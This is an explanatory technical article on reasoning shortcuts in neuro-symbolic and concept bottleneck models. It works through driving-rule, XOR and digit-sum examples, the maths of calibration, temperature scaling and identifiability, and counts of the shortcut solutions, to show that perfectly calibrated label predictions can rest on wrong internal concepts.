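# Can Well-Calibrated Predictions Rest on the Wrong Internal Concepts?

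## What does it mean for a prediction to rest on the wrong concepts?

Most neural networks turn an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction through steps that people cannot easily read. Some models first turn the input into a short list of named facts about it, which researchers call concepts ("there is a pedestrian", "the light is red"), and then compute the prediction, or label ("stop", "go"), from those concepts. This design should let people check the reasons for a prediction and let engineers reuse the concepts in a new task. Both benefits disappear if the concept named "pedestrian" does not track pedestrians.

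Developers usually test such models by counting how often their labels are right. They may also check calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The question is whether a model can pass both tests while its internal concepts are wrong.

### Two stages and one training signal

The first stage, the concept extractor f, is a neural network that maps an input to concept values or to probabilities over them. The second stage, the label map β, is the function from concept values to the label.

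*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, illustrates the two stages with a simplified task from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. The rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. For one image, the extractor might output a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the model treats the two as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. In general, the probability of a label is the total probability of all the concept combinations that β maps to it. This total doesn't show how much each combination contributed, so an extractor that output 0.2 for the red light and 0.9 for the pedestrian would also give "stop" a probability of 0.92.

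Training normally uses inputs paired with their correct labels. The concepts usually get no supervision of their own, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive. Training compares the predicted label with the correct one and passes the error back through the label map to the extractor, which learns whatever concept values produce the correct labels. The people who wrote the rule chose the names "pedestrian" and "red light", but this procedure doesn't ensure that the concepts with those names correspond to pedestrians and red lights.

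Two kinds of model fit this description. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, people write the label map in advance, as a logical rule or a program, and only the extractor is learned. In a concept bottleneck model, the label map is learned too. Koh and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), describe a model that predicts features such as bone spurs from an image, then predicts the severity of arthritis from those features. Their models train on concept annotations, but some later variants don't. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one that takes its concepts from a language model and its supervision from CLIP. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and the supervision is only as reliable as those scores.

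In the neuro-symbolic case, which is simpler, the label map is assumed to be correct, so any fault must lie in the concepts.

### The pedestrian who counts as a red light

Whether labels can determine concepts depends first on the label map. The table below compares the driving rule with an invented rule that also gives the reason for stopping.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Driving rule | Talkative rule |
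|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | go |
| yes | no | stop | stop for pedestrian |
| no | yes | stop | stop for light |
| yes | yes | stop | stop for both |

A label map is injective if it gives each concept combination a different label. The talkative rule is injective, since its four combinations have four different labels. The driving rule is not, because three combinations share the label "stop".

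Suppose training produces an extractor that switches on its red-light concept whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never switches on its pedestrian concept.

| What is in the scene | What the extractor outputs | Resulting label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | stop |
| red light only | red light only | stop | stop |
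| both | red light only | stop | stop |

The last two columns agree in every row. This model stops for every pedestrian, but always for the wrong reason. Its training loss is still as low as that of a model with the right concepts. More data of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every possible scene. Under the talkative rule, the same extractor would give "stop for light" when a pedestrian crosses at a green light, and training would penalize that answer.

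Marconato, Morettin and colleagues state in their overview that the fault does no harm if the model is used only to decide whether to stop or go. It does harm when somebody relies on the concepts themselves. A person who asks why the car stopped is told "red light" when there is only a pedestrian in the road. The overview takes a worse case from earlier work, in which an autonomous ambulance reuses the extractor under a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. Because the extractor mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road.

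Too little training data can cause the same kind of fault in tasks that look safer. In MNIST-Addition, a standard benchmark, a model must predict the sum of two handwritten digits. Suppose the training set has only two examples, a 4 and a 5 labeled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. A model can fit both by reading every digit correctly, but also by reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. More data can help here. A third example, with two 4s and the label 8, would rule out the second reading, which gives 6.

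### True concepts, learned concepts and the map between them

Researchers distinguish the true concepts, g, which describe what is in the scene, from the learned concepts, c, which the extractor outputs. A learned concept is mis-grounded when it does not track the thing its name refers to. In the example, the red-light concept is mis-grounded because it also responds to pedestrians, and the pedestrian concept is mis-grounded because it responds to nothing.

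The concept remapping α is a function from true to learned concepts that captures all such errors. Its value α(g) is the extractor's average output over all inputs whose true concepts are g. The first two columns of the table above show the remapping for the faulty driving model. When grounding is correct and each image is unambiguous, α is the identity, so every combination maps to itself. A remapping can also spread probability over several combinations. For a lone pedestrian, an extractor might put half its probability on "pedestrian only" and half on "red light only", and the model would still predict "stop" with certainty.

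A reasoning shortcut is a solution that fits the labels as well as possible while its concepts are mis-grounded. In symbols, it is a remapping α that some extractor can produce and that meets two conditions:

- α is not the identity
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support

The support is the set of true concept combinations that occur in the data. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the second condition does not constrain that row of the table.

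The second condition separates a shortcut from an ordinary mistake. An extractor that overlooks pedestrians in fog also has a faulty concept, but it leads the model to predict "go" on images labelled "stop". This raises the loss, and better training or more examples can lower it again. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define shortcuts as the cases where those remedies are not enough because the model has already reached the maximum likelihood, meaning that it assigns the highest possible probability to the labels in the training data. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) calls shortcuts "invisible at the label level".

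The last term in this group, identifiability, describes a learning problem as a whole. Concepts are identifiable when every model that fits the label distribution perfectly must have the intended concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura et al., 2026) treats identifiability as a constraint problem, where the question is whether exactly one concept mapping satisfies the constraints. In the driving task several do, so the concepts are not identifiable. A training run may still learn the right concepts, but the labels don't favor them over the other mappings that fit. Only experiments can show how often real runs learn the wrong ones.

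### How researchers came across the problem

Neuro-symbolic researchers encountered mis-grounded concepts before they had a settled name for them. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced a programming language that connects neural networks to probabilistic logic programs. They trained a digit reader only on the sums of digit pairs, without labels for individual digits. The overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues lists this work among the early observations of shortcuts, but the explicit reports of wrong concepts appear in the extended version, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019).

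One of its experiments used three digit images, with the third always the sum of the first two. The network quickly learned to read every image as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. Manhaeve and colleagues then added a penalty for outputs with too little variety. The network still collapsed with a penalty weight of 2, gave results that varied from run to run at 4, and consistently learned the right digits at 8.

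Their coin experiment is closer to the driving example. Each image showed two different coins, and the label gave only whether they had landed on the same side. Two networks each had to pick out one coin and classify it as heads or tails. Four solutions fit these labels equally well, because the networks can swap coins, and both can reverse heads and tails. Of 100 training runs, 56 failed to solve the task, 11 found the intended solution and 33 found one of the others. So three quarters of the successful runs learned unintended concepts, as one would expect if all four solutions were equally likely. With ten added examples that also labeled one of the coins, 92 of 100 runs found the intended solution.

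Another early observation cited in the overview comes from *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2020), by Chang, Flokas and Lipson. They studied SATNet, a logic solver that can be used as a neural network layer and had appeared to solve Sudoku puzzles from pictures. Without labels for the individual digit images, it solved none of the test puzzles. This is a failure of grounding, but not a shortcut as defined above, because the wrong answers revealed the failure.

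The phrase "reasoning shortcut" has an older, different meaning. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) used it for question-answering models that find an answer by matching words when they should be combining several pieces of evidence. The present meaning dates from February 2023, when *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues) studied models that learn a sequence of tasks with shared concepts. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) connected shortcuts to the optima of the training loss. It also described a network that was trained to predict whether three bits contain an odd number of ones and learned the wrong bits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gave the full formal definition in May. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti,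 Marconato and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theory to models that also learn their label map.

Digits, coins and bits are toy problems, and most of the measurements in this literature still come from small benchmarks.

### What calibration measures

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) defines calibration for classifiers in the same way. Of all the inputs to which a model assigns a label with probability 0.3, 30% should have that label. In practice, researchers often check only the label the model ranks first, and they call its probability the model's confidence.

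The usual score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Take 200 dashcam images, with invented numbers:

| Average confidence | Images | Correct labels | Accuracy | Gap |
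|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.055, so confidence and accuracy differ by 5.5 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the last. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

Guo and colleagues made ECE their main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Pavlovic notes in *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) that it remains widely used, despite several papers arguing against it. The result depends on the number of groups chosen, and according to *V-ECE* (2026) the standard estimate tends to be too high. A model can also score well without its confidence being informative. If it is right on 98% of images and gives every one a confidence of 0.98, its ECE is 0, but its confidence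 doesn't help identify the 2% it gets wrong. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this problem in settings where accuracy is high.

Researchers can work on these known weaknesses of ECE as a measure of label confidence with better estimators, but those estimators would not detect mis-grounded concepts. ECE uses only the model's confidence in its label and whether that label was right, so two models with identical label probabilities get identical scores, even if one of them mistakes every pedestrian for a red light.

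## Can a model with the wrong concepts be perfectly calibrated?

Yes, and basic probability is enough to prove it. Training on labels rewards a model for assigning each label its true probability, and a model that does so is perfectly calibrated. Both points hold even if the model has the wrong concepts, as long as those concepts still lead to the right label probabilities.

### From maximum likelihood to calibration

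Let p*(y | x) be the true probability of label y for input x, and let p(y | x) be a model's predicted probability. The true probability is always 0 or 1 if every image has exactly one correct label, but it can lie in between if the labels are noisy.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues show that a neuro-symbolic predictor reaches maximum likelihood if and only if p equals p* on essentially every input that can occur. They assume unlimited data, labels that depend on the input only through the true concepts, and a model that has the correct label map. The result follows from a standard identity. For a single input, the model's average log-likelihood is

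−H(p*) − KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H measures how unpredictable the label is and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so the likelihood is highest exactly when p = p*.

Suppose the true probability that an image has label 1 is 0.9. A model that predicts 0.9 gets an average log-likelihood of 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. An overconfident model that predicts 0.99 gets −0.470, and an underconfident one that predicts 0.7 gets −0.441.

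A model that gives the true probabilities (p = p*) is calibrated. Whenever it gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, the true probability is also 0.9, so the average true probability over all such inputs is 0.9, as calibration requires. The same reasoning works for any other value. Simeone (2026) gives this proof in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, in a version that also covers more than two labels.

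The argument does not depend on how the model arrived at p. Wrong concepts can produce the same p when the label map is not injective, as with the driving rule. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) similarly write that a concept bottleneck model can be well calibrated on its labels while its explanations are unreliable.

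Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so the proof doesn't guarantee that trained models are calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that even the best model in a limited family can be miscalibrated. In their example, logistic regression is fit to two overlapping classes. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but the regression produces a miscalibrated sloping curve because it fits the data better.

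But calibration requires much less than reaching the optimum. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its stated probabilities would lower its loss. This holds for strictly proper losses, such as log loss and squared error, for which stating the true probability is the only way to minimize the average loss. The researchers suggest that this is why modern networks are often well calibrated. If replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 would reduce the loss, a few extra layers could make that change, so a well-trained network has probably made it already. This mechanism adjusts the label probabilities, so it would work the same way in a model with the wrong concepts.

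### Same label probabilities, same scores

Few trained models are perfectly calibrated, but two models with identical label probabilities have the same expected calibration error (ECE) even if both are badly calibrated. The same is true of many other scores. This result comes from an elementary derivation, not a published theorem.

Take two extractors, f₁ and f₂, that lead to the same label probabilities on every input:

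β(f₁(x)) = β(f₂(x)) for every x

On any labelled test set, a score that depends only on the inputs, the correct labels and the model's label probabilities stays the same when f₂ replaces f₁. The replacement doesn't change the inputs or the correct labels, and by assumption it doesn't change the label probabilities either.

This is true for a test set of any size and with any amount of label noise, whether the models are good or bad. The argument covers most of what developers measure:

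- accuracy, which compares the most probable label with the correct one
- log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label
- the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome
- ECE, with any number of groups and any correction for small samples
- reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence
- calibration within subgroups, such as images taken at night

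Testing calibration within subgroups doesn't distinguish the two models. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), describes a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. Even if an auditor chose the group of images that really show a pedestrian, membership in the group would depend only on the images, so both models would face the same test and get the same result.

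A model at maximum likelihood passes every test of this kind. Its label probabilities are correct on each input, so they are calibrated within any group of inputs. An auditor who sorted the images by whether the model's faulty red-light concept was active would therefore find no miscalibration in the label probabilities.

Gopalan and Hu describe a model as perfectly calibrated if its stated probabilities fit real labels as well as they fit labels drawn at random from those probabilities. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) extends this idea to four increasingly demanding tests, in which an examiner tries to tell real outcomes from ones simulated with the model's probabilities. The examiner sees only individuals and their outcomes in the easiest test and can also read the model's code in the hardest. A model whose probabilities equal the true ones (p = p*) passes all four, because its simulated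 outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones. The examiner might find a wrong concept in the code, but that wouldn't help them tell the outcomes apart.

Simeone's notes help explain why wrong concepts do no harm in a car that only has to stop or go. They show that an agent maximizing its average payoff needs only the probabilities of whatever affects that payoff. For the emergency ambulance, this includes whether pedestrians are present, which can't be determined from the probability of "stop".

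The argument requires the two models to agree on every input in the test set. Extractors that agree on all the training images may differ on new ones. If no training image shows a pedestrian together with a red light, a model might predict "go" for that scene, and a test set that includes the scene would reveal the mistake. Label scores can therefore detect wrong concepts, but only where they lead to different label probabilities than the right concepts would.

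### Why recalibration cannot repair the concepts

Developers often adjust a model's probabilities after training to improve its calibration. The most popular method is temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by changing a single number. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) analyze it in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. One way to write it is to raise each label probability to a power t and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

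new probability of label k = pₖᵗ ÷ (p₁ᵗ + p₂ᵗ + …)

Setting t below 1 makes the model less confident, and setting it above 1 makes it more confident. Developers choose the t that gives the lowest log loss on a separate set of labeled examples. This procedure uses only the label probabilities and the correct labels, so two models for which these are the same get the same t and the same adjusted probabilities.

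The two extractors from the earlier example disagreed about a dashcam image, but both led to a probability of 0.92 for "stop". Setting t = 0.5 changes both probabilities to √0.92 ÷ (√0.92 + √0.08) ≈ 0.77, but the extractors still disagree completely about what is in the road.

A lower loss after recalibration does not show that a model's concepts have improved. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) explains that, for two labels, temperature scaling leaves refinement unchanged, which is the part of a score that reflects how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. Any improvement in the expected log loss must therefore come from better calibration.

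Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method, adjusts the logarithms of all the label probabilities together, and the invariance argument applies to it as well. Mattei and Loureiro also mention methods in which a second neural network sets the temperature. If that network could read the first model's internal layers, it might set different temperatures for two models whose label probabilities match. But it would still change only the label probabilities and not the extractor, so the red-light concept would still respond to pedestrians.

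### A noisy task with two equally good readings

The faulty model in the driving example was trivially calibrated because it assigned 100% probability to every prediction and was always right. A task with noisy labels is a more demanding test of calibration.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues use a task without noise, in which an image shows two bits and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Inverting both bits never changes whether they differ, so the label stays the same. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a model 20 times on pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them learned the inversion, reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

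We can add invented noise that flips the label at random 10% of the time. The correct label map then gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 if the bits differ and 0.1 if they are the same. The table compares an extractor that reads the bits correctly with one that inverts both.

| True bits | Correct extractor | Inverting extractor | Probability of label 1, both models | Actual share of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
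| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.1 | 10% |

The last two columns match in every row, so both models are perfectly calibrated. Each is 90% confident in its preferred label and is right 90% of the time. Both have an expected log loss of 0.325 and an expected Brier score (the squared error in the probability of label 1) of 0.09, and no model can do better on either. On any test set, they also get the same images wrong.

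Yet the inverting extractor gets every bit wrong and assigns probability 1 to each wrong reading. The calibrated 90% confidence in the label doesn't reveal this, because the uncertainty in the label comes entirely from noise in the label map.

### A calibrated model that has learned nothing

The inverting model at least had to learn to distinguish the digits, but calibration alone doesn't require this, even when the label map is injective.

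Suppose that each image shows one bit, the label is the value of that bit, and half of the images show a 1. An extractor always gives 1 a probability of 50%, whatever the image shows. Half of the labels are 1, so the model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, even though its concept has no connection to the image.

Gopalan and Hu point out the well-known fact that always predicting the average label is perfectly calibrated, just as predicting the true probabilities is. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain with one who is slightly miscalibrated on some days but almost perfectly accurate on the rest. The second is much more useful, although only the first is perfectly calibrated.

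*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on a finite test set, an uninformative model that always predicts the base rate can have a lower measured ECE than one that reports the true probabilities. For example, 100 days might each have a slightly different chance of rain, all close to 50%. If only identical forecasts are grouped together, each truthful forecast forms its own group. It either rains or doesn't on that day, so the gap in each group is about 0.5, and so is the ECE. A forecaster who says 50% every day has a single group of 100 days, with an expected gap of about 0.04. Wider groups would reduce the truthful forecaster's measured error.

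The extractor that always outputs 50% does poorly on other label scores. Its accuracy is 50% and its log loss is 0.693, while a correct extractor would reach 100% and 0. The constant extractor is therefore not a reasoning shortcut, because a reasoning shortcut fits the labels as well as possible. A developer who checks accuracy alongside calibration would notice the constant extractor but not the model that inverts both bits.

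### Right concepts with overconfident labels

Good concepts don't guarantee calibrated labels either. In the noisy XOR task, a label map that doesn't account for the noise would give label 1 a probability of 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. With a correct extractor, the model would then be 100% confident in every prediction but right only 90% of the time.

Combining the two extractors with the two label maps gives four models:

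| Extractor | Label map | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | includes noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 | right |
| inverting | includes noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 | wrong |
| correct | ignores noise | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | infinite | right |
| inverting | ignores noise | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | infinite | wrong |

Every combination of good or bad calibration and right or wrong concepts occurs, so neither calibration nor correct concepts implies the other. The log loss is infinite in the last two rows because these models sometimes give the correct label a probability of zero. Temperature scaling can't correct these predictions, since 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. Replacing each predicted probability of 1.0 with the observed frequency of 0.9 would fix the calibration in both rows, but the concepts in the last row would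 still be wrong.

The test labels can hide the overconfidence. If several annotators label each image and each makes an independent mistake 10% of the time, a majority vote removes most of the noise. The label map that ignores the noise then looks almost perfect when measured against the votes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related problem in a small simulated task, where annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases. Temperature scaling based on majority votes reduced the ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the votes, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split.

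When the label map ignores the noise, the correct extractor has an infinite loss, so if the extractor is still learning, training moves it away from the correct solution. The model can fit the labels by reading the first bit with certainty and giving the correct value of the second bit a probability of only 0.9. The predicted probability that the bits differ is then 0.9 when they do and 0.1 when they don't, which matches the data exactly. The label predictions are calibrated again, but the extractor now gives a 10% probability to the wrong value of a perfectly legible digit.

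In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues prove a related result about tasks in which the true concepts don't fully determine the label. In these tasks, the only maximum-likelihood solutions may be ones that spread probability over several concept combinations. This is the case in the XOR task with the faulty label map, because an extractor that is certain of both bits, rightly or wrongly, cannot produce the 90% confidence needed to match the labels.

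## When does the label map leave the concepts undetermined?

Whether wrong concepts can lead to the right label probabilities depends on the label map β, the data and what the extractor can learn. Most of the theory starts with the neuro-symbolic case, in which β is fixed and correct. It also assumes unlimited data and an extractor that can learn any function from images to concept probabilities.

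### Why matching labels don't imply matching concepts

If p is the extractor's probability distribution over concept combinations, a probabilistic model's label distribution is

β(p) = Σ p(c) × β(c)

The sum runs over all combinations c, and β(c) is the label distribution for combination c. Let f* be the correct extractor, which gives each image's true combination a probability of 1. Only the true label probabilities maximize the likelihood, so an extractor f achieves the maximum exactly when β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) on essentially every input x.

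In their overview, Marconato and colleagues derive a non-identifiability result from this condition. If β maps two different concept distributions to the same label distribution, and that label distribution occurs in the data, then f* is not the only extractor that reaches maximum likelihood. The two concept distributions need not be ones that f* outputs.

The proof constructs another one:

1. Let p and p′ be the two concept distributions, so that p ≠ p′ but β(p) = β(p′).
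2. Take all inputs whose true label distribution is β(p). Such inputs exist, because the collection includes only concept distributions that lead to label distributions in the data.
3. For each of these inputs, f*(x) can equal at most one of p and p′. Let the new extractor f output one that differs from f*(x).
4. On all other inputs, let f(x) = f*(x).

The label distribution stays the same on every input, so f also reaches maximum likelihood. But its concepts are wrong on every input chosen in step 2. These inputs make up a nonzero share of the data, because each image has one of finitely many true combinations.

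In the driving task, p could be certainty about "pedestrian only" and p′ certainty about "red light only". The new extractor then outputs "red light only" for every scene with just a pedestrian, and "pedestrian only" for every scene with just a red light. For scenes with both, it can output either. It gets the concepts wrong in every image labeled "stop", but the model still predicts every label correctly.

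The converse also holds. If no two concept distributions in the collection lead to the same label distribution, then β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) implies f(x) = f*(x). The labels therefore determine the concepts exactly when β is injective on this collection.

### What "injective" has to mean

If each combination has one certain label, a concept distribution gives label y a probability of 1 exactly when it puts all its probability on combinations that β maps to y. If there is only one such combination, the distribution is unique, but if there are two, the extractor can put all its probability on either one or divide it between them. The labels therefore determine the concepts in the data exactly when β maps only one combination to each observed label.

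This count must include every combination the extractor could output, not only those in the data. Suppose a training set contains only empty roads and red lights with no pedestrian. In the data, "go" always comes from "neither" and "stop" always comes from "red light only". But the extractor can still output "pedestrian only" for every red light, since β also maps that combination to "stop".

The confusion set of the true combination contains every combination with the same label, including itself. In the driving task, the confusion set of a lone pedestrian has three members, and that of an empty road has one. At maximum likelihood, the model therefore always identifies the concepts correctly when it predicts "go", but may get them wrong when it predicts "stop".

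In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and colleagues write that neuro-symbolic tasks rarely have just one combination of concepts behind each label. One reason is that there are usually far more combinations of concepts than labels. BDD-OIA, the full dashcam dataset, has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four yes-or-no labels, which allow 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) combinations of concepts but at most 16 combinations of labels.

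### Noisy labels need a stricter condition

When labels are probabilistic, they can leave the concepts undetermined even if each concept value has its own label distribution. Suppose the concept is the color of a traffic light and the label records whether a driver stopped. Suppose also that drivers always stop at red, never at green and half the time at amber.

| True light | Share of drivers who stop | What a faulty extractor outputs | Predicted probability of "stopped" |
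|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | red | 1 |
| green | 0 | green | 0 |
| amber | 1/2 | half red, half green | 1/2 |

The faulty model predicts the true label probability in every row, so its predictions are perfectly calibrated and no model can fit the labels better. It does this without ever giving amber any probability, because an even mix of red and green has the same effect on the label as amber.

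A condition from linear algebra rules out such cases. Let B be a matrix with one row for each label and one column for each concept combination, where each column is the label distribution for that combination. The formula for β(p), which Bortolotti and colleagues also use for probabilistic logic models, then becomes Bp. If the columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, the labels determine the concepts. This is because if Bp = Bp′, then B(p − p′) = 0, and with independent columns this is possible only if p = p′.

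In the example, the columns for red, amber and green are (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). The amber column is half the red column plus half the green one. Three columns with two entries each can never be linearly independent, but a more detailed label would help. Suppose the label could also be "slowed down", and that half the drivers at amber stopped while the other half slowed down. The columns would then be (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1, 0), which are independent because no mix of red and green could account for the drivers who slowed down.

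Independence is sufficient but not always necessary. If each image has one true combination, the labels determine the concepts exactly when no observed combination's column is a weighted average of other columns. For example, if the data contained only red and green lights, the original two labels would be enough to determine the concepts, because giving any probability to the wrong color would make the label less than certain. Research on shortcuts mostly covers deterministic labels, and these two conditions for noisy labels are elementary algebra rather than published theorems.

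### Counting the shortcuts

When labels are deterministic, researchers can count the wrong solutions. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues count the remappings α that send each true combination to a single learned one. They assume that each image shows its concepts unambiguously. The number of these remappings that fit the labels perfectly is

Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support]

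The sum runs over all such α, and each term is 1 if α meets the condition in brackets and 0 if it doesn't. The identity always meets it, so the total is at least 1. Every other remapping that meets it is a deterministic shortcut.

The sum has a simple form if all combinations occur in the data and the extractor can learn any function. Suppose M combinations share a label. To keep the label correct, α must send each of them to one of these M. There are M choices for each of the M combinations, so the label contributes a factor of M^M. The choices for one label don't affect those for another, so the sum equals the product of these factors over all labels.

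For the XOR of two bits, 00 and 11 share the label 0, while 01 and 10 share the label 1. A remapping fits the labels if it sends each combination to one with the same label, which can be done in 2² = 4 ways for each pair. So 4 × 4 = 16 of the 256 possible remappings fit the labels, and 15 of those are shortcuts. Four of the 16 keep all the combinations distinct: the identity, one that inverts both bits, one that swaps them, and one that does both. The other 12 merge combinations, for example by reading 11 as 00.

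*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) describes shortcuts as symmetries, which are reversible relabelings of the concepts that leave the output unchanged. This approach produces the same confusion sets, but in this example it covers only the four reversible maps and so omits most of the shortcuts.

In the driving rule, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps fit, 26 of them shortcuts. The overview also uses a version with a third concept, a green light, where the car may go only if the light is green and there is no red light or pedestrian. One of the eight combinations then leads to "go" and seven lead to "stop". This gives 7⁷ = 823,543 maps, all but one of them shortcuts, which is more than 30,000 times as many shortcuts as with two concepts.

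| Task | Combinations behind each label | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative driving rule | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR of two bits | 2, 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Driving, two concepts | 1, 3 | 27 | 26 |
| XOR of three bits | 4, 4 | 65,536 | 65,535 |
| Driving, three concepts | 1, 7 | 823,543 | 823,542 |
| Sum of two digits | from 1 to 10 | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | all but one |

The figure for digit sums applies to an extractor that reads both digits together, and it is completely different for one that must read each digit separately. For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues divide the concepts into three groups: going forward or stopping, turning left, and turning right. One label corresponds to 280 concept combinations, which contribute a factor of 280²⁸⁰ to a product with 904 digits.

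These numbers count the wrong solutions but don't measure how likely training is to find one. They also give equal weight to a map that gets one rare combination wrong and a map that gets nearly everything wrong.

Changing the reasoning method doesn't remove any of these shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues prove that DeepProbLog has the same deterministic shortcuts as two alternatives, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The semantic loss penalizes a network for giving probability to concepts that contradict the label, and Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. If an extractor is certain of a combination of concepts that implies the correct label, it satisfies the rule completely under all three methods.

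### Mixtures of shortcuts

The counts include only extractors that are certain of their concepts. In a probabilistic model whose extractor can output any distribution, a single deterministic shortcut is enough to create infinitely many others. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ both lead to the true label probabilities p*. Mixing their outputs in proportions λ and 1 − λ gives

λ × p* + (1 − λ) × p* = p*

The mixture therefore also reaches maximum likelihood, whatever the proportions, even if one of the two extractors is the correct one. The extractor that split its probability for a lone pedestrian evenly between "pedestrian only" and "red light only" is such a mixture.

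If labels are deterministic, there are no other solutions. To reach maximum likelihood, a model must give the correct label a probability of 1, so it must put all its probability on combinations with that label. These form the confusion set, and any distribution over that set is a mixture of its members.

Some models cannot represent all of these mixtures. For example, a model that treats concepts as independent cannot represent an even mix of 00 and 11. The two bits always agree in that mix, but two independent bits, each with a 50% chance of being 1, agree only half the time.

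Under fuzzy logic, a mixture can fit worse than the solutions it combines. By default, Logic Tensor Networks compute the truth of "a or b" as a + b − ab. If an extractor assigns 0.5 to both "pedestrian" and "red light", the truth of "pedestrian or red light" is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Assigning 1 to either concept would raise this to 1, so training favors certainty over the mixture.

### When a count of zero is enough

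In a probabilistic model with deterministic labels, every solution is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the identity is the only deterministic solution, it is therefore the only solution, and no shortcuts exist.

Bortolotti and colleagues extend this result to other models through a condition they call extremality. It concerns any two concept combinations with different most probable labels. When the probability is divided between them, in any proportion, the highest label probability must be strictly lower than the highest that either combination gives when it has all the probability.

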